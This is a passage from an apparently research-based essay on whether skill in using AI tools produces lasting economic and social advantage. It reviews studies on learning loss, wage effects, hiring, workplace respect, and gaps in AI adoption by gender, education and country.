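Both models assume that people learn less when AI does the work. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) by having 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI assistance. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a test of concepts, code reading and debugging that they took afterwards without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the difference was about 0.74 standard deviations,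 which would place a typical developer from the AI group behind roughly three-quarters of the other group.

How developers used the AI seemed to matter. Those who asked it conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand largely kept the benefit of practice, while those who delegated the work scored lowest. But Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned only access to AI, and developers chose how to use it. Some may have delegated because they were already struggling or were less interested in the library.

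In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor designed to give hints instead of answers, or without AI. During practice, pupils with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In an exam without AI, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss, but pupils who had used it did not clearly outperform those who had practised without AI.

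People can use AI without learning less. Participants in the experiment by Cruces and colleagues did no worse on follow-up questions after using AI, though those questions only tested their understanding of a single case.

A loss of learning affects rank only if some people lose more than others. The gap would grow if people who were already behind also delegated more to AI, and there is some evidence that they do. Longer-standing Claude users delegated less than newer ones, and the less-educated participants in the study by Cruces and colleagues were more likely to paste in the AI's whole answer. But delegating a lot can also be a sign of knowing exactly what to ask for. In Claude Code, a typical expert prompt sets off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice prompt.

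These experiments also tested what people could do alone. A developer who delegated everything may have become better at instructing AI, and neither experiment would have detected it. She would still be worse at debugging what the AI wrote, so her skill at directing AI could improve while her skill at checking its work declined.

### Why a lead might fade

People have often lost technical advantages as technology changed. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), David Deming and Kadeem Noray used American job advertisements to measure how quickly employers changed the skills they asked for. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start out earning considerably more than other graduates, but this advantage shrinks quickly as they gain experience. Deming and Noray attribute this to skills becoming obsolete. An experienced programmer keeps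 learning, but some of what she learned earlier stops being useful, and each year's new graduates arrive with current skills.

Skills can also become less scarce while remaining useful. In *Learning by Doing* (2015), the economist James Bessen argues that workers first learn a new technology mostly on the job, because nobody yet knows the best way to use it or how to teach it. Once the technology and the methods become standard, schools can teach the skill and employers can recognise it. His best-known example is the power loom in nineteenth-century New England, where weavers' wages took decades to rise substantially. Standardisation erodes the early learners' lead, but it can raise ordinary workers' pay, because they can take a recognised skill to another employer.

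An AI company can standardise a skill by building it into the product, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a small example of an interface doing the same. The study had 128 participants, of whom 35 used image generators at least weekly. With an ordinary interface, these frequent users rated the match between their images and what they had wanted at 19.7 on average, compared with 17.6 for the other participants. With an interface that drew out what users wanted, frequent users averaged 21.8 and the others 21.9. The difference with the ordinary interface narrowly missed statistical significance, so there may have been no real gap for the new interface to close.

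Teaching can spread a skill quickly. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that brief instruction helped students in an introductory programming course write better prompts for learning.

AI interfaces also change far faster than looms did. In mid-2025, people mostly chatted with Claude, but a year later they increasingly used it for long tasks carried out by agents. In Anthropic's June report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Someone very good at steering a draft through 13 rounds would have less use for that skill with an agent, and would benefit more from being able to say everything important at the start. Tasks change too. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months.

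### Losing the trick, keeping the lead

The evidence for fading is strongest for particular tricks and tools, and a lead based only on those seems unlikely to last more than a year or two. But people with such a lead may also have advantages that carry over to new tools. Longer-standing Claude users in the February 2026 sample had signed up before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and they still did better months after its release. If they gained their advantage by using Claude, at least some of it survived a change of model. An advantage that came from their education or a technical job would be even less likely to disappear with a new model.

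The simple rule therefore leaves something out. Each new tool can create a new lead as an old one fades:

*G*ₜ₊₁ = *r* × *G*ₜ + *n*

Here *n* is the new lead gained by adapting faster to this year's tools. With a persistence factor of 0.7, a person who starts 4 points ahead and gains 1.2 new points every year will stay 4 points ahead indefinitely, even though less than a fifth of the original lead remains after five years. If a different person adapts fastest each year, no lasting ranking forms. The speed of obsolescence matters less in this version than whether the same people keep adapting first. Research on knowledge gaps in the news suggests that they might, since better-educated people tended to learn about each new topic sooner.

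People who start behind may not need to match the leaders, though. In Claude Code, most of the benefit of knowing the subject came between the novice and intermediate levels, and experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. If directing skill follows a similar pattern, people who reach basic competence will lose little by staying behind the best. The danger is greater for those who remain novices because they never change their first habits, or because AI does the work that would have taught them more.

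A persistence factor somewhat below 1 for techniques, and close to 1 for habits and subject knowledge, fits the evidence better than a lead that compounds. No study has yet found the same people pulling steadily further ahead in AI skill, but this is weak evidence against compounding because hardly anyone has looked for it over more than a few months. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage data mostly record people applying skills they already have, while controlled experiments can measure learning only on a much smaller scale. Neither method would easily detect a persistence factor of 1.1.

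A temporary lead could also have permanent effects if people use it to gain something that lasts longer. Deming and Noray found that as graduates in fast-changing technical fields gain experience, they tend to move into occupations that change more slowly. Similarly, an analyst who is best with AI for only two years could win a promotion in that time and keep the better job long after her colleagues catch up.

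## Does the skill bring higher pay, better jobs and standing?

An analyst who uses AI to do better work for two years can gain a lasting promotion from it only if her employer notices the improvement and has a reason to reward it. Employers often have no such reason, so a skill can make someone more productive for years without raising her pay.

### Who keeps the gain

Suppose an accountant prepares ten tax returns a week for a firm that charges $500 for each. With AI she prepares twelve, so the firm takes in another $1,000 a week. If she has a fixed salary, the firm's owners keep all of it at first. If rival firms also use AI and cut their fees to win clients, customers end up with much of it. The AI company can take a share by charging more for the model. The accountant could also stop at ten returns and have an easier week, a benefit that won't appear in her pay.

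Suppose an accountant can prepare twelve returns with an AI model, up from ten without it. Her pay will rise mainly if another firm would offer her more, or if her own firm fears that one might. The size of the raise depends on what her replacement could do. If any accountant could prepare twelve returns with the same model, the firm would lose little if she left. If most could prepare only eleven, she could bargain over the value of one return, not the full gain of two. A model that is easy to use well can therefore raise output a great deal and leave skilled users little to bargain over. A self-employed accountant doesn't need to persuade an employer, but she keeps the gain only until her competitors catch up.

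Inequality can still grow even if workers receive some of the gain and the least skilled receive most. The economist Andrew Leigh makes this argument in a November 2026 essay, *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*. When AI does a task a worker used to do, part of the income from that task moves from workers to the owners of capital. Suppose a junior employee earns $40,000, a senior one earns $80,000, and a third person has $100,000 from investments. AI then raises the junior's pay to $50,000 and the investor's income to $160,000, while the senior's pay stays the same. Wages become more equal, because the senior now earns 1.6 times as much as the junior instead of twice as much, but the investor's income rises from 2.5 times the junior's to 3.2 times.

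Leigh draws on a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth. Wealthier households gain more, and their gains compound. At a return of 5% a year, $100,000 grows to about $265,000 in twenty years, and at 7% it grows to about $387,000. An advantage in capital can therefore last in a way that nobody has yet shown for an advantage in AI skill. Leigh also worries that a few AI companies could charge every bank, law firm and shop for access. How much they can charge will depend on how easily customers can switch to another model.

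The first half of this argument depends on whether pay follows output. Experiments have found that AI narrows gaps in what people produce, but Leigh says only that wage gaps might narrow if pay follows. Many American workers don't expect it to. In a poll described in Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 51% thought the benefits of AI at work would go only or mostly to owners and executives, and 6% thought most or all would go to workers. Groundwork is an advocacy group, and the poll measures expectations, not incomes.

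### Survey answers linked to Danish payrolls

The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can link workers' survey answers about AI to official records of their earnings. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They worked in eleven occupations that AI chatbots could plausibly affect, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. The payroll records run to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

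Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users. The gap was about 9% for users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots and about 4% for other users. But the same people had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how pay changed in each group:

effect = (change in users' pay) − (change in non-users' pay)

If chatbot users' earnings rose from 109 to 116.6 and non-users' from 100 to 107, both groups gained 7%. The estimated effect of using a chatbot would then be zero, although users would still earn 9% more. The actual estimates were very close to zero for both earnings and hours, and precise enough to rule out an average effect on earnings larger than 2%. Like the pay premium for using a computer in the 1980s, the premium for using a chatbot seems to reflect who the users were.

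This comparison works only if users' and non-users' pay would have changed at the same rate without chatbots. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, so Humlum and Vestergaard adjusted for that. Consistent with their result, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Users' gains may have been too small to show up in their pay. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saved at 3% and described the effect of productivity on wages as weak. If employers passed on a tenth of that gain, pay would rise by 0.3%, which the study could not distinguish from zero. At the same rate, someone who saved an hour in an eight-hour day would get a raise of about 1.3%. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other work tasks.

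The study measured use, not skill, so the average could hide gains among a skilled minority. If a tenth of users had earned 10% more because of AI and the rest had gained nothing, the average effect would be 1%, which is within the margin of error. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for gains among people who used chatbots daily, had started early, or reported saving more than an hour a day, and found none. These are rough substitutes for skill, because people who use AI a lot don't always use it well, and many overestimate the time it saves them. The records also end before AI agents came into wide use. Most Danish workers in these occupations negotiate pay once a year, so by then they had only had about two chances to ask for a raise.

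Among Danish chatbot users, jobs changed more than pay did. After ChatGPT's release, users became more likely than non-users to change occupation, especially by moving into IT support and office work. There was no sign of this difference before the release, which makes it less likely that users were simply people who change jobs often. Users who switched tended to enter better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

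Those 12 points cannot all be credited to AI. People often change occupation for more money, and the comparison group was Danish workers in general, not people who switched without using a chatbot. Better-paid occupations accounted for about 3 of the points. The move may also have led to the AI use, if newcomers turned to chatbots because they were new. Still, this is the only result in the payroll records that looks like a pay gain from AI, and it suggests that people may benefit by getting into jobs they could not have done before rather than by earning more in the jobs they have.

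### What job advertisements reward

Employers advertise higher pay for jobs that require AI skills. For *Pay and Beyond*, Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2025) studied about ten million American vacancies from 2018 to 2025. In the latest version of their results, the share of vacancies requiring AI skills rose from 1–1.5% before ChatGPT to nearly 3.5% at the end of 2025, and the extra pay advertised for these jobs rose to almost 30%.

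Much of this premium may be for skill in building AI, such as training a model, rather than skill in using it, such as asking a chatbot to draft a report. Castaneda and colleagues counted a vacancy as an AI job if it mentioned any of 279 skills in artificial intelligence and machine learning, so their figure covers both. Employers were already paying a premium for AI skills before ChatGPT, when hardly any of these jobs can have involved directing a chatbot.

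The size of the premium also depends on which jobs are compared. Castaneda and colleagues adjusted the 30% figure for industry, state, and the education and experience required, but they don't list occupation. A bank that pays machine-learning engineers more than clerks would add to the premium even if it paid nothing extra for AI skills within either job. *New Skills, Higher Pay* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026) makes a much stricter comparison, between vacancies in the same occupation, industry, firm and county. It covers skills that employers rarely requested in 2010–11 but often requested later, and only some of these are AI skills.

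Two British estimates also differ widely. Fabian Stephany, one of Castaneda's co-authors, describes a premium of 23% in the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages* (2026). Castaneda and colleagues cite a lower estimate by Garcia-Lazaro and colleagues.

| Estimate | Skills covered | Extra pay |
|---|---|---|
| Castaneda and colleagues, US, end of 2025 | Any AI or machine-learning skill | Almost 30% |
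| World Economic Forum, UK | AI-related skills | 23% |
| Garcia-Lazaro and colleagues, UK | AI and cybersecurity skills | About 9% |
| Koll and colleagues, US, 2010–2024 | Any newly emerging skill | 2–4% |

None of these figures isolates the skill of directing a chatbot or an agent. The strict American estimate is probably the best guide to what an ordinary employee might gain by adding a new skill to an existing job, though AI skill could be worth more or less than the average new skill. A premium of that size would also be much easier to reconcile with the Danish payroll data than a 30% premium.

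Advertised pay has other limits. Only about 36% of the vacancies in Castaneda's sample stated a salary, and advertisements don't show who got the job or what that person earned. They do show some benefits besides pay. AI vacancies were more likely than comparable ones to mention remote work and parental leave, even within the same occupation, but there was little sign of an advantage in paid leave or help with tuition.

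### Adding AI skills to a CV

Researchers can get around some of these problems by inventing job applicants. For *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, showed them pairs of made-up CVs, and asked them to choose one candidate from each pair to interview. The researchers randomly varied whether a CV mentioned AI skills and whether the candidate had a certificate for them. AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by roughly 8 to 15 percentage points.

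The table covers candidates who were not at a disadvantage in age or education. If neither CV were preferred, each would have a 50% chance of being chosen. The ranges cover different kinds of evidence for the skill, from the candidate's own statement to a university certificate.

| Job | Chance of an interview with AI skills | Recruiters who wrote negatively about AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 60–71% | 22.0% |
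| Office assistant | 55–60% | 24.8% |
| Graphic designer | About 50–62% | 43.8% |

The result for office assistants is the most relevant to this question because their CVs listed skills such as writing prompts and automating reports. The engineers had a larger advantage, but it is harder to interpret because some of their skills involved building software with AI.

AI skills also made up for some disadvantages. When an office assistant of about 60 competed with one of about 32, the older candidate had a 35% chance of an interview without AI skills and about a 50% chance with an AI certificate. Certificates made little difference for most candidates, but a university certificate in AI was especially valuable to office assistants without a degree. If real employers behave this way, AI skill could help people overtake others who are favored for their age or schooling, which would weaken an existing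 hierarchy.

But the method probably exaggerates the advantage. Recruiters had to pick one of two similar candidates and had nothing at stake, so even a slight preference could decide the choice. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute also funded the research. And because applicants compete for interviews, listing AI skills on a CV no longer helps anyone if every applicant does it. Stephany and colleagues acknowledge that AI makes polished claims easy to produce.

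Experiments with real employers have had mixed results. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov sent 1,185 applications to British vacancies for *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*. Adding AI qualifications made no statistically significant difference to callbacks overall, though employers may value them more now. In another British experiment, reported by Carrier Management (2024), employers shortlisted applicants with AI qualifications for jobs that paid 12% more on average for men and 13% more for women. These figures compare pay across different jobs, not offers for the same job. Both experiments tested formal qualifications, which are a weak measure of how well someone directs a chatbot.

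### First jobs

A person has to be hired to earn anything from a skill, and young people have had more trouble getting hired in some of the occupations where AI is most useful. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll data that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen sharply since 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied the CVs of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment fell at adopting firms relative to others, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, not because they dismissed more. Hosseini and Lichtinger attribute this to AI taking over some tasks juniors used to do and letting firms do the rest with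 fewer people.

The Danish records do not fit this account. Humlum and Vestergaard also found fewer young workers in exposed occupations, but the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%, between October 2022 and December 2024. Encouraging chatbot use could have lowered that share by at most a third of a point at the 43% of workplaces that did so, or 0.14 points overall. Adoption therefore explains at most about a quarter of the decline and may explain none of it.

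Both results could be right. A firm that hires a specialist to build AI into its operations has probably changed more than one that tells its staff they may use a chatbot, and the American data run a year longer. But firms that hire such specialists may also differ from other firms in ways that affect junior hiring. The Danish study compares adopters with non-adopters, so it would show no difference if employers everywhere stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later.

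Other explanations have little to do with AI. Leigh cites research that attributes most of the American slowdown to working from home, because new staff are harder to train and supervise remotely. He also cites an Australian government report finding that entry-level employment there has mostly held up.

If AI is reducing junior hiring, it is dividing people more by when they started work than by how well they use AI. A 23-year-old who directs agents expertly may lose out to a mediocre user of 35 who was hired before the slowdown. Young people already use AI often. The World Economic Forum's *The next AI divide is between learning and earning* (2026) describes a survey of users of Goodwall, a youth-skills app, in which 91% used AI at least weekly. The article, written by the heads of Goodwall and HP's foundation, argues that such users often lack contacts, savings or a first client. Both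 organisations have training programmes to promote, and people on a skills app are not typical, but the argument agrees with older research on internet use, which found that people with the same skill got different benefits from it.

### Does using AI earn respect?

A translator might earn more by using AI but lose the respect of other translators. In four experiments with more than 4,400 people, reported in 2025, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people expected to be seen as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and that others did see them that way. This social penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task. Managers who used AI themselves were also more favourable to job candidates who did.

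Stephany and colleagues also found that the result depended on who was judging. Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly chose software engineers with AI skills about 75% of the time, while those who rarely used it had a much weaker preference. The doubts about graphic designers resemble the penalty in the earlier experiments, since a recruiter may wonder whether the work reflects the candidate's talent or the image generator's capabilities. As more managers use AI, the penalty should fall in most office jobs, but it may last longer in work that people value partly because a person made it.

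There is little good evidence that employers now reward visible AI use in appraisals and promotions. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey by Google and the polling company Ipsos that classed only 5% of American workers as "AI fluent" and linked fluency to career advantages. Google sells AI tools, so it has an interest in that finding. Workers counted as fluent if they had redesigned or reorganised significant parts of their work with AI. Senior staff usually have more freedom to do that than junior staff, so some of them may be fluent because they were promoted, rather than the reverse.

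The penalty also gives people a reason to hide their AI use. A consultant who hides hers may still gain standing from an excellent report, but her colleagues will credit her writing ability or insight rather than her skill with AI.

### Good jobs and AI use

In Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), the largest recent survey of American working conditions, 52% of employees who use AI at least weekly have a quality job, compared with 32% of those who never use it. The study covers more than 17,000 workers and defines a quality job by pay, safety and respect, opportunities to grow, a say in decisions, and control over hours and workload. According to Chalfant, the reported benefits of AI are concentrated among people likely to hold upper-level positions.

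Much of the difference in job quality probably predates AI, as all of the Danish earnings gap did. The study's definition of a quality job also includes having a say over new technology at work. More than 11,000 people answered Gallup's survey in both of its first two years, so researchers could check whether those who started using AI moved into better jobs sooner than similar people who didn't.

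AI may still be making good jobs better. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that employees with advanced AI tools were more satisfied with their jobs and more likely to intend to stay (Fortune, 2026). Nearly 40% of workers said AI had improved their job satisfaction. If the tools go mainly to people in good jobs, the quality of working life could become more unequal even while pay stays the same, but access would be at least as much the cause as skill.

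Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* went much further and described AI fluency as "a skills gap hardening into a class gap in real time." Its main evidence was that Anthropic's longer-standing users had a higher success rate, which may only mean that more capable people signed up first. It had no data on those users' earnings or promotions.

Skill with AI would mark what Weber called a status group only if people recognised who had it and honoured them for it. Neither is generally true yet. Employers can't easily see the skill, and colleagues may think less of someone for using AI at all. People who build AI come closer, since employers seek them out and pay them well, but their position rests on engineering skills that most users don't have. Among ordinary users, frequent AI use is mostly a sign of already having a good job. Skill with AI may help someone get an interview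 or enter a new occupation, but there is no good evidence so far that it raises pay within a job.

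## Can the advantage be passed on or kept from others?

A skill that barely affects pay today could shape careers later if some groups have far more opportunity to learn it. A father who uses AI at work might teach his daughter to spot a bad answer, which would give her a head start without taking anything from other children. An employer might buy AI tools only for its managers, so that other staff can't practise. Only the employer's choice is social closure in the strict sense, but either could make an advantage outlast the people who first had it.

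Most of the evidence is about who uses AI, not how well they use it. Frequent use doesn't guarantee skill, but people who never use AI can't become skilled with it, so gaps in use are a reasonable place to start.

### Gaps between people in the same job

For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations, about a year before the survey behind their payroll results. By then 41% had used ChatGPT for work. Use was more common among younger and less experienced workers, which might weaken an existing hierarchy, but also among higher earners, which might strengthen it.

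Higher earners were slightly more likely to have used ChatGPT. Among workers in the same occupation who were alike in age, experience, wealth and sex, someone who earned twice as much as another was about 6 percentage points more likely to have used it. The difference was about 3 points among those who also shared a workplace and did similar tasks. Years of schooling and school grades did not predict use within these occupations.

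The gap between men and women was much larger. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was still 12 points when the men also had the same workplace, similar tasks and similar personal characteristics, so those factors explain only about a quarter of it.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) draws on a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom used generative AI at work. Men were 4.1 percentage points more likely to use it than women. The gap was concentrated in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, where men were 7.5 points more likely to use it than women in the same occupation. Women were therefore missing out on practice mainly in the jobs where AI is likely to be most useful.

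The gap has since narrowed, but it may have stopped narrowing. *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) describes a Harvard synthesis of 76 sources in which 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI. Men were 22% more likely to use it over the whole period, but the relative gap has stayed at around 16% since early 2025. Women also spent less time using the most popular tools, and the difference was greater for the most advanced products.

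### When everyone has access

Giving men and women the same access to AI does not remove the gender gap in its use. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Cranney and colleagues, 2024) uses two studies that offered people the chance to try AI tools, and women were still less likely to take it.

To test whether information would help, Humlum and Vestergaard told a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on their tasks. This changed the workers' beliefs for at least two weeks, but they did not use ChatGPT any more than before. Many workers who thought it could halve the time a task took still had no plans to use it. Of these, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted it. Women more often cited training, and men more often cited employers' rules.

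When workers say they need training, part of the reason may be reluctance to try something new. Those who had already used ChatGPT were less likely to say they needed it. Some people may therefore need a first attempt at using AI more than a course.

Education seems to matter less to whether people use AI once they have a tool and a reason to use it. In the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, less-educated participants were almost as likely as more-educated ones to use the assistant they were given. The education gap in everyday use is far larger. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, reports that in 2025, 49% of highly educated people in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 22% of people with little education.

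That gap is still smaller than the gap in internet use was at a similar level of adoption. Watanabe matched each country's AI use in 2025 with the year when about the same share of its people used the internet. In Spain, for example, 37.9% of people used AI in 2025 and 36.6% used the internet in 2003. The difference in use between highly educated and less-educated Spaniards was 30 percentage points for AI and 56 for the internet. Across the 16 countries Watanabe could match, the median gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet.

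Some of this improvement reflects the larger number of graduates in Europe today. Matches that accounted for education levels were possible in only seven or eight countries, and in those the AI gap was about 10 or 11 points smaller than the internet gap. The comparison also leaves out most countries where the internet spread early, and it counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who uses it all day.

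### Who gets to practise

Young people in Singapore differ in whether and how they use AI. In The Straits Times' *The Singaporean workers who feel AI has nothing to do with them* (2026), Irene Ng and three co-authors describe trying for four months to recruit lower-income young adults for a study of AI. Many didn't use AI and felt they knew too little to take part, while higher-income young adults were eager to talk about it.

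In the team's survey, less-educated young workers used AI less often and rated themselves as less proficient. They were also less likely to give clear instructions, provide examples or assign the chatbot a role. These are self-reports, and part of the measured difference may not affect results, because assigning a role no longer reliably improves answers, though clear instructions and good examples probably still do.

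Ng and colleagues attribute the gap to three barriers. Delivery riders and shop assistants rarely meet AI in their work. They are less likely to own a laptop, which is better than a phone for experimenting. They also have little reason to spend their free time learning AI, since it neither improves nor threatens their current jobs. That choice is sensible until a supervisor's job opens up that requires AI skill, and the researchers worry that it may then be too late to catch up.

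Parents and friends could widen or narrow this gap. A teenager whose mother uses AI agents at work can watch her correct them and ask why. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses internet browsing data to document a divide between households in private use of AI. But a household that uses AI doesn't necessarily teach its children to use it well, and teenagers may well learn more from one another than from their parents.

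Paying for better AI could give some families a further advantage. Only 7% of the Danish workers subscribed to ChatGPT Plus in the winter of 2023–24. Who pays may matter little if free models are good enough for learning, but if the most useful agents still require a subscription, children in richer families will get more practice with them, as Cheng's students at the elite university did with better tools.

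### Schools that forbid AI

A school rule can leave students with unequal practice in using AI even if it applies equally to everyone. Humlum and Vestergaard describe a survey experiment by Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson with 514 Norwegian university students. Women used ChatGPT less, wrote less effective prompts and responded more strongly to bans. According to *Are women missing out on AI?*, an essay on this research, bans opened a very large gap between men and women. Students who obeyed a ban would get less practice than those who ignored it.

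*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey study from Italy, found gender gaps in whether and how people used AI, even after adjusting for every other factor it measured. It also cites Norwegian evidence that women use AI much more when their university permits it, and evidence that skill with chatbots improves women's job prospects more than men's. Clear rules on what students may do could therefore be a cheap way to narrow the gap. But the Norwegian students were answering a survey, and the effect might be smaller in real classrooms.

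*Who gets to use ChatGPT?* (2026) surveyed 20,242 students in 58 countries and found that those in more digitally developed countries were more likely to use ChatGPT. Students' country of study predicted their use better than their citizenship did. The most important link between digital development and use was functional access, meaning whether students could use the tool in practice. Support from universities and support in students' own languages had more indirect effects.

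An Indian student in Germany might therefore use ChatGPT about as much as her German classmates. This suggests the local environment can overcome a disadvantage from home. But students who go abroad tend to be richer or more ambitious than those who stay, so they might have used AI more wherever they studied.

### Employers and countries

The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* reports that employer encouragement and the provision of tools are among the strongest predictors of whether a worker uses AI, and far stronger than formal AI training. Differences in employer encouragement and in the workforce together statistically account for more than 95% of the gap in AI use between the United States and five of the six European countries surveyed.

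That doesn't prove that encouragement caused the difference, since employers may encourage AI mainly where it suits the work. But it fits with Danish workers' reports that their employers had stopped them from using AI. Henseke also found that employees in jobs exposed to AI were more likely to use it if they had a say in workplace decisions, after adjusting for education and the kind of tasks they did. People with more influence at work seem to get more practice with AI, whether or not anyone means to keep it from the rest.

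Across Europe, the share of workers using AI on the job in 2024 ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. In countries where more workers regularly used computers or received training, workers in jobs exposed to AI were more likely to use it. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI saves 2.3% of working hours in the United States and 1.4% in Europe, or about 55 and 34 minutes of a 40-hour week. These averages include people who don't use AI.

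Poorer countries could fall further behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that high-income countries with skilled workforces and good digital infrastructure will benefit faster, and cites a forecast that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Much of that difference would come from industry and infrastructure, which individual skill could not replace.

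### Which skills better-paid jobs take up

Formal credentials don't yet keep many people from using AI, since nobody needs a licence to direct a chatbot. They could become a barrier if employers began to require expensive ones. Changes in what jobs require can also make it harder to move up, even if no one intends to exclude anyone.

In *Structurally Conditioned Diffusion Reproduces Skills-Based Stratification*, Cantillan and Bucca (2026) studied how such requirements spread between 873 American occupations from 2015 to 2024. Their data covered 161 skills, abilities and kinds of knowledge. They counted an occupation as specialised in any of these that were relatively more important in that occupation than in the economy as a whole.

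Cantillan and Bucca studied how skill requirements spread between occupations from 2015 to 2024. For example, if medical administrators were specialised in digital record-keeping in 2015 and nurses were not, that counted as an opportunity for the requirement to spread to nurses. It counted as having spread if nurses had become specialised in it by 2024. Cantillan and Bucca found about 17.3 million such opportunities and compared those where a requirement could spread to a better-paid occupation with those where it could spread to a worse-paid one.

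| Kind of requirement | Spread to better-paid occupations | Spread to worse-paid occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and social skills | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Physical and sensory skills | 10.3% | 19.5% |

Better-paid occupations often adopted analytical requirements from worse-paid ones, but seldom physical requirements. A warehouse worker who becomes faster and more dexterous may get no closer to a manager's job, because managers' jobs don't start requiring dexterity. Cantillan and Bucca describe this as indifference rather than exclusion, since the better-paid jobs lack the tasks and routines that would make physical skills useful.

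The percentages look more precise than they are. If nursing starts to require a skill that fifty worse-paid occupations already require, that single change counts as fifty upward moves. The data also can't show whether the new requirement came from any of those occupations or from something else, such as a new records system. In models that accounted for how similar the occupations were, the difference between upward and downward movement was clear for physical skills but much weaker for thinking and social skills. The exception was broadly useful abilities such as deductive reasoning, which moved up most easily.

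Directing an AI system is more like reasoning than lifting, so employers will probably be quick to require it for better-paid jobs. That could help a call-centre worker who has learned to do it well, because she would already have a skill those jobs require. But it would also add a requirement for a warehouse worker who has never had a reason to practise. The study tracked job requirements rather than workers and did not measure AI skill, so it can't show which effect will be larger.

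Cantillan and Bucca suggest combining physical skills with related analytical ones, such as manual precision with quality analysis, and creating short credentials that build on one another. They did not test either idea.

### Does training close the gap?

The most encouraging evidence comes from a trial at the Catholic University of Murcia in Spain. González García and Pallarés (2026), in *Impact of generative AI on university students’ digital competences*, studied 169 microeconomics students in five classes. On the first day, three classes had a workshop on using chatbots to learn, which taught students to try the problem themselves first, describe it in full, define their terms, break it into steps and refine the answers. During the course, these students also received step-by-step hints on their practice tests, while the other two classes learned only whether their answers were right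 or wrong.

Students rated five of their digital skills from 1 to 5 before and after the course, and González García and Pallarés measured the share who gave themselves the top rating. Compared with the other classes, that share rose by 24 percentage points for giving instructions to a computer system and by about 15 points for finding information. Among students who had started below the median, it rose by 18 to 37 points on each of the five skills. Those who had started above the median had a clear gain on only one skill, and the share of them who gave themselves the top rating for judging risks to personal data fell by 12 points.

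The measure made this apparent levelling likely, because a student who begins with a 5 can't go any higher. Students in the untrained classes had rated themselves higher on average at the start, which left them less room to rise. In Verí's analysis, self-ratings of AI skill have almost no relation to tested skill. González García and Pallarés suggest that the fall in the stronger students' ratings might even be a sign of learning, if those students had become more aware of what they didn't know.

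The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students. If they always meant to train two of the three face-to-face classes and one of the two online ones, there were only six ways to do it. Even if the training did nothing, the allocation that made it look best would come up one time in six. The trial also can't separate the effect of the workshop from that of the better feedback on practice tests, which might have helped students without any AI.

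Trials with professionals are less encouraging. Guidance on prompting did not help the consultants with the case that GPT-4 got wrong, and information alone did not lead Danish workers to use ChatGPT more. Neither trial provided a full training programme or followed people long enough to measure pay or promotion. A better trial would randomly assign training and practice time to low-paid workers, then measure a year later what they could do with AI and what jobs they had.

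### Free subscriptions and the EU's literacy rule

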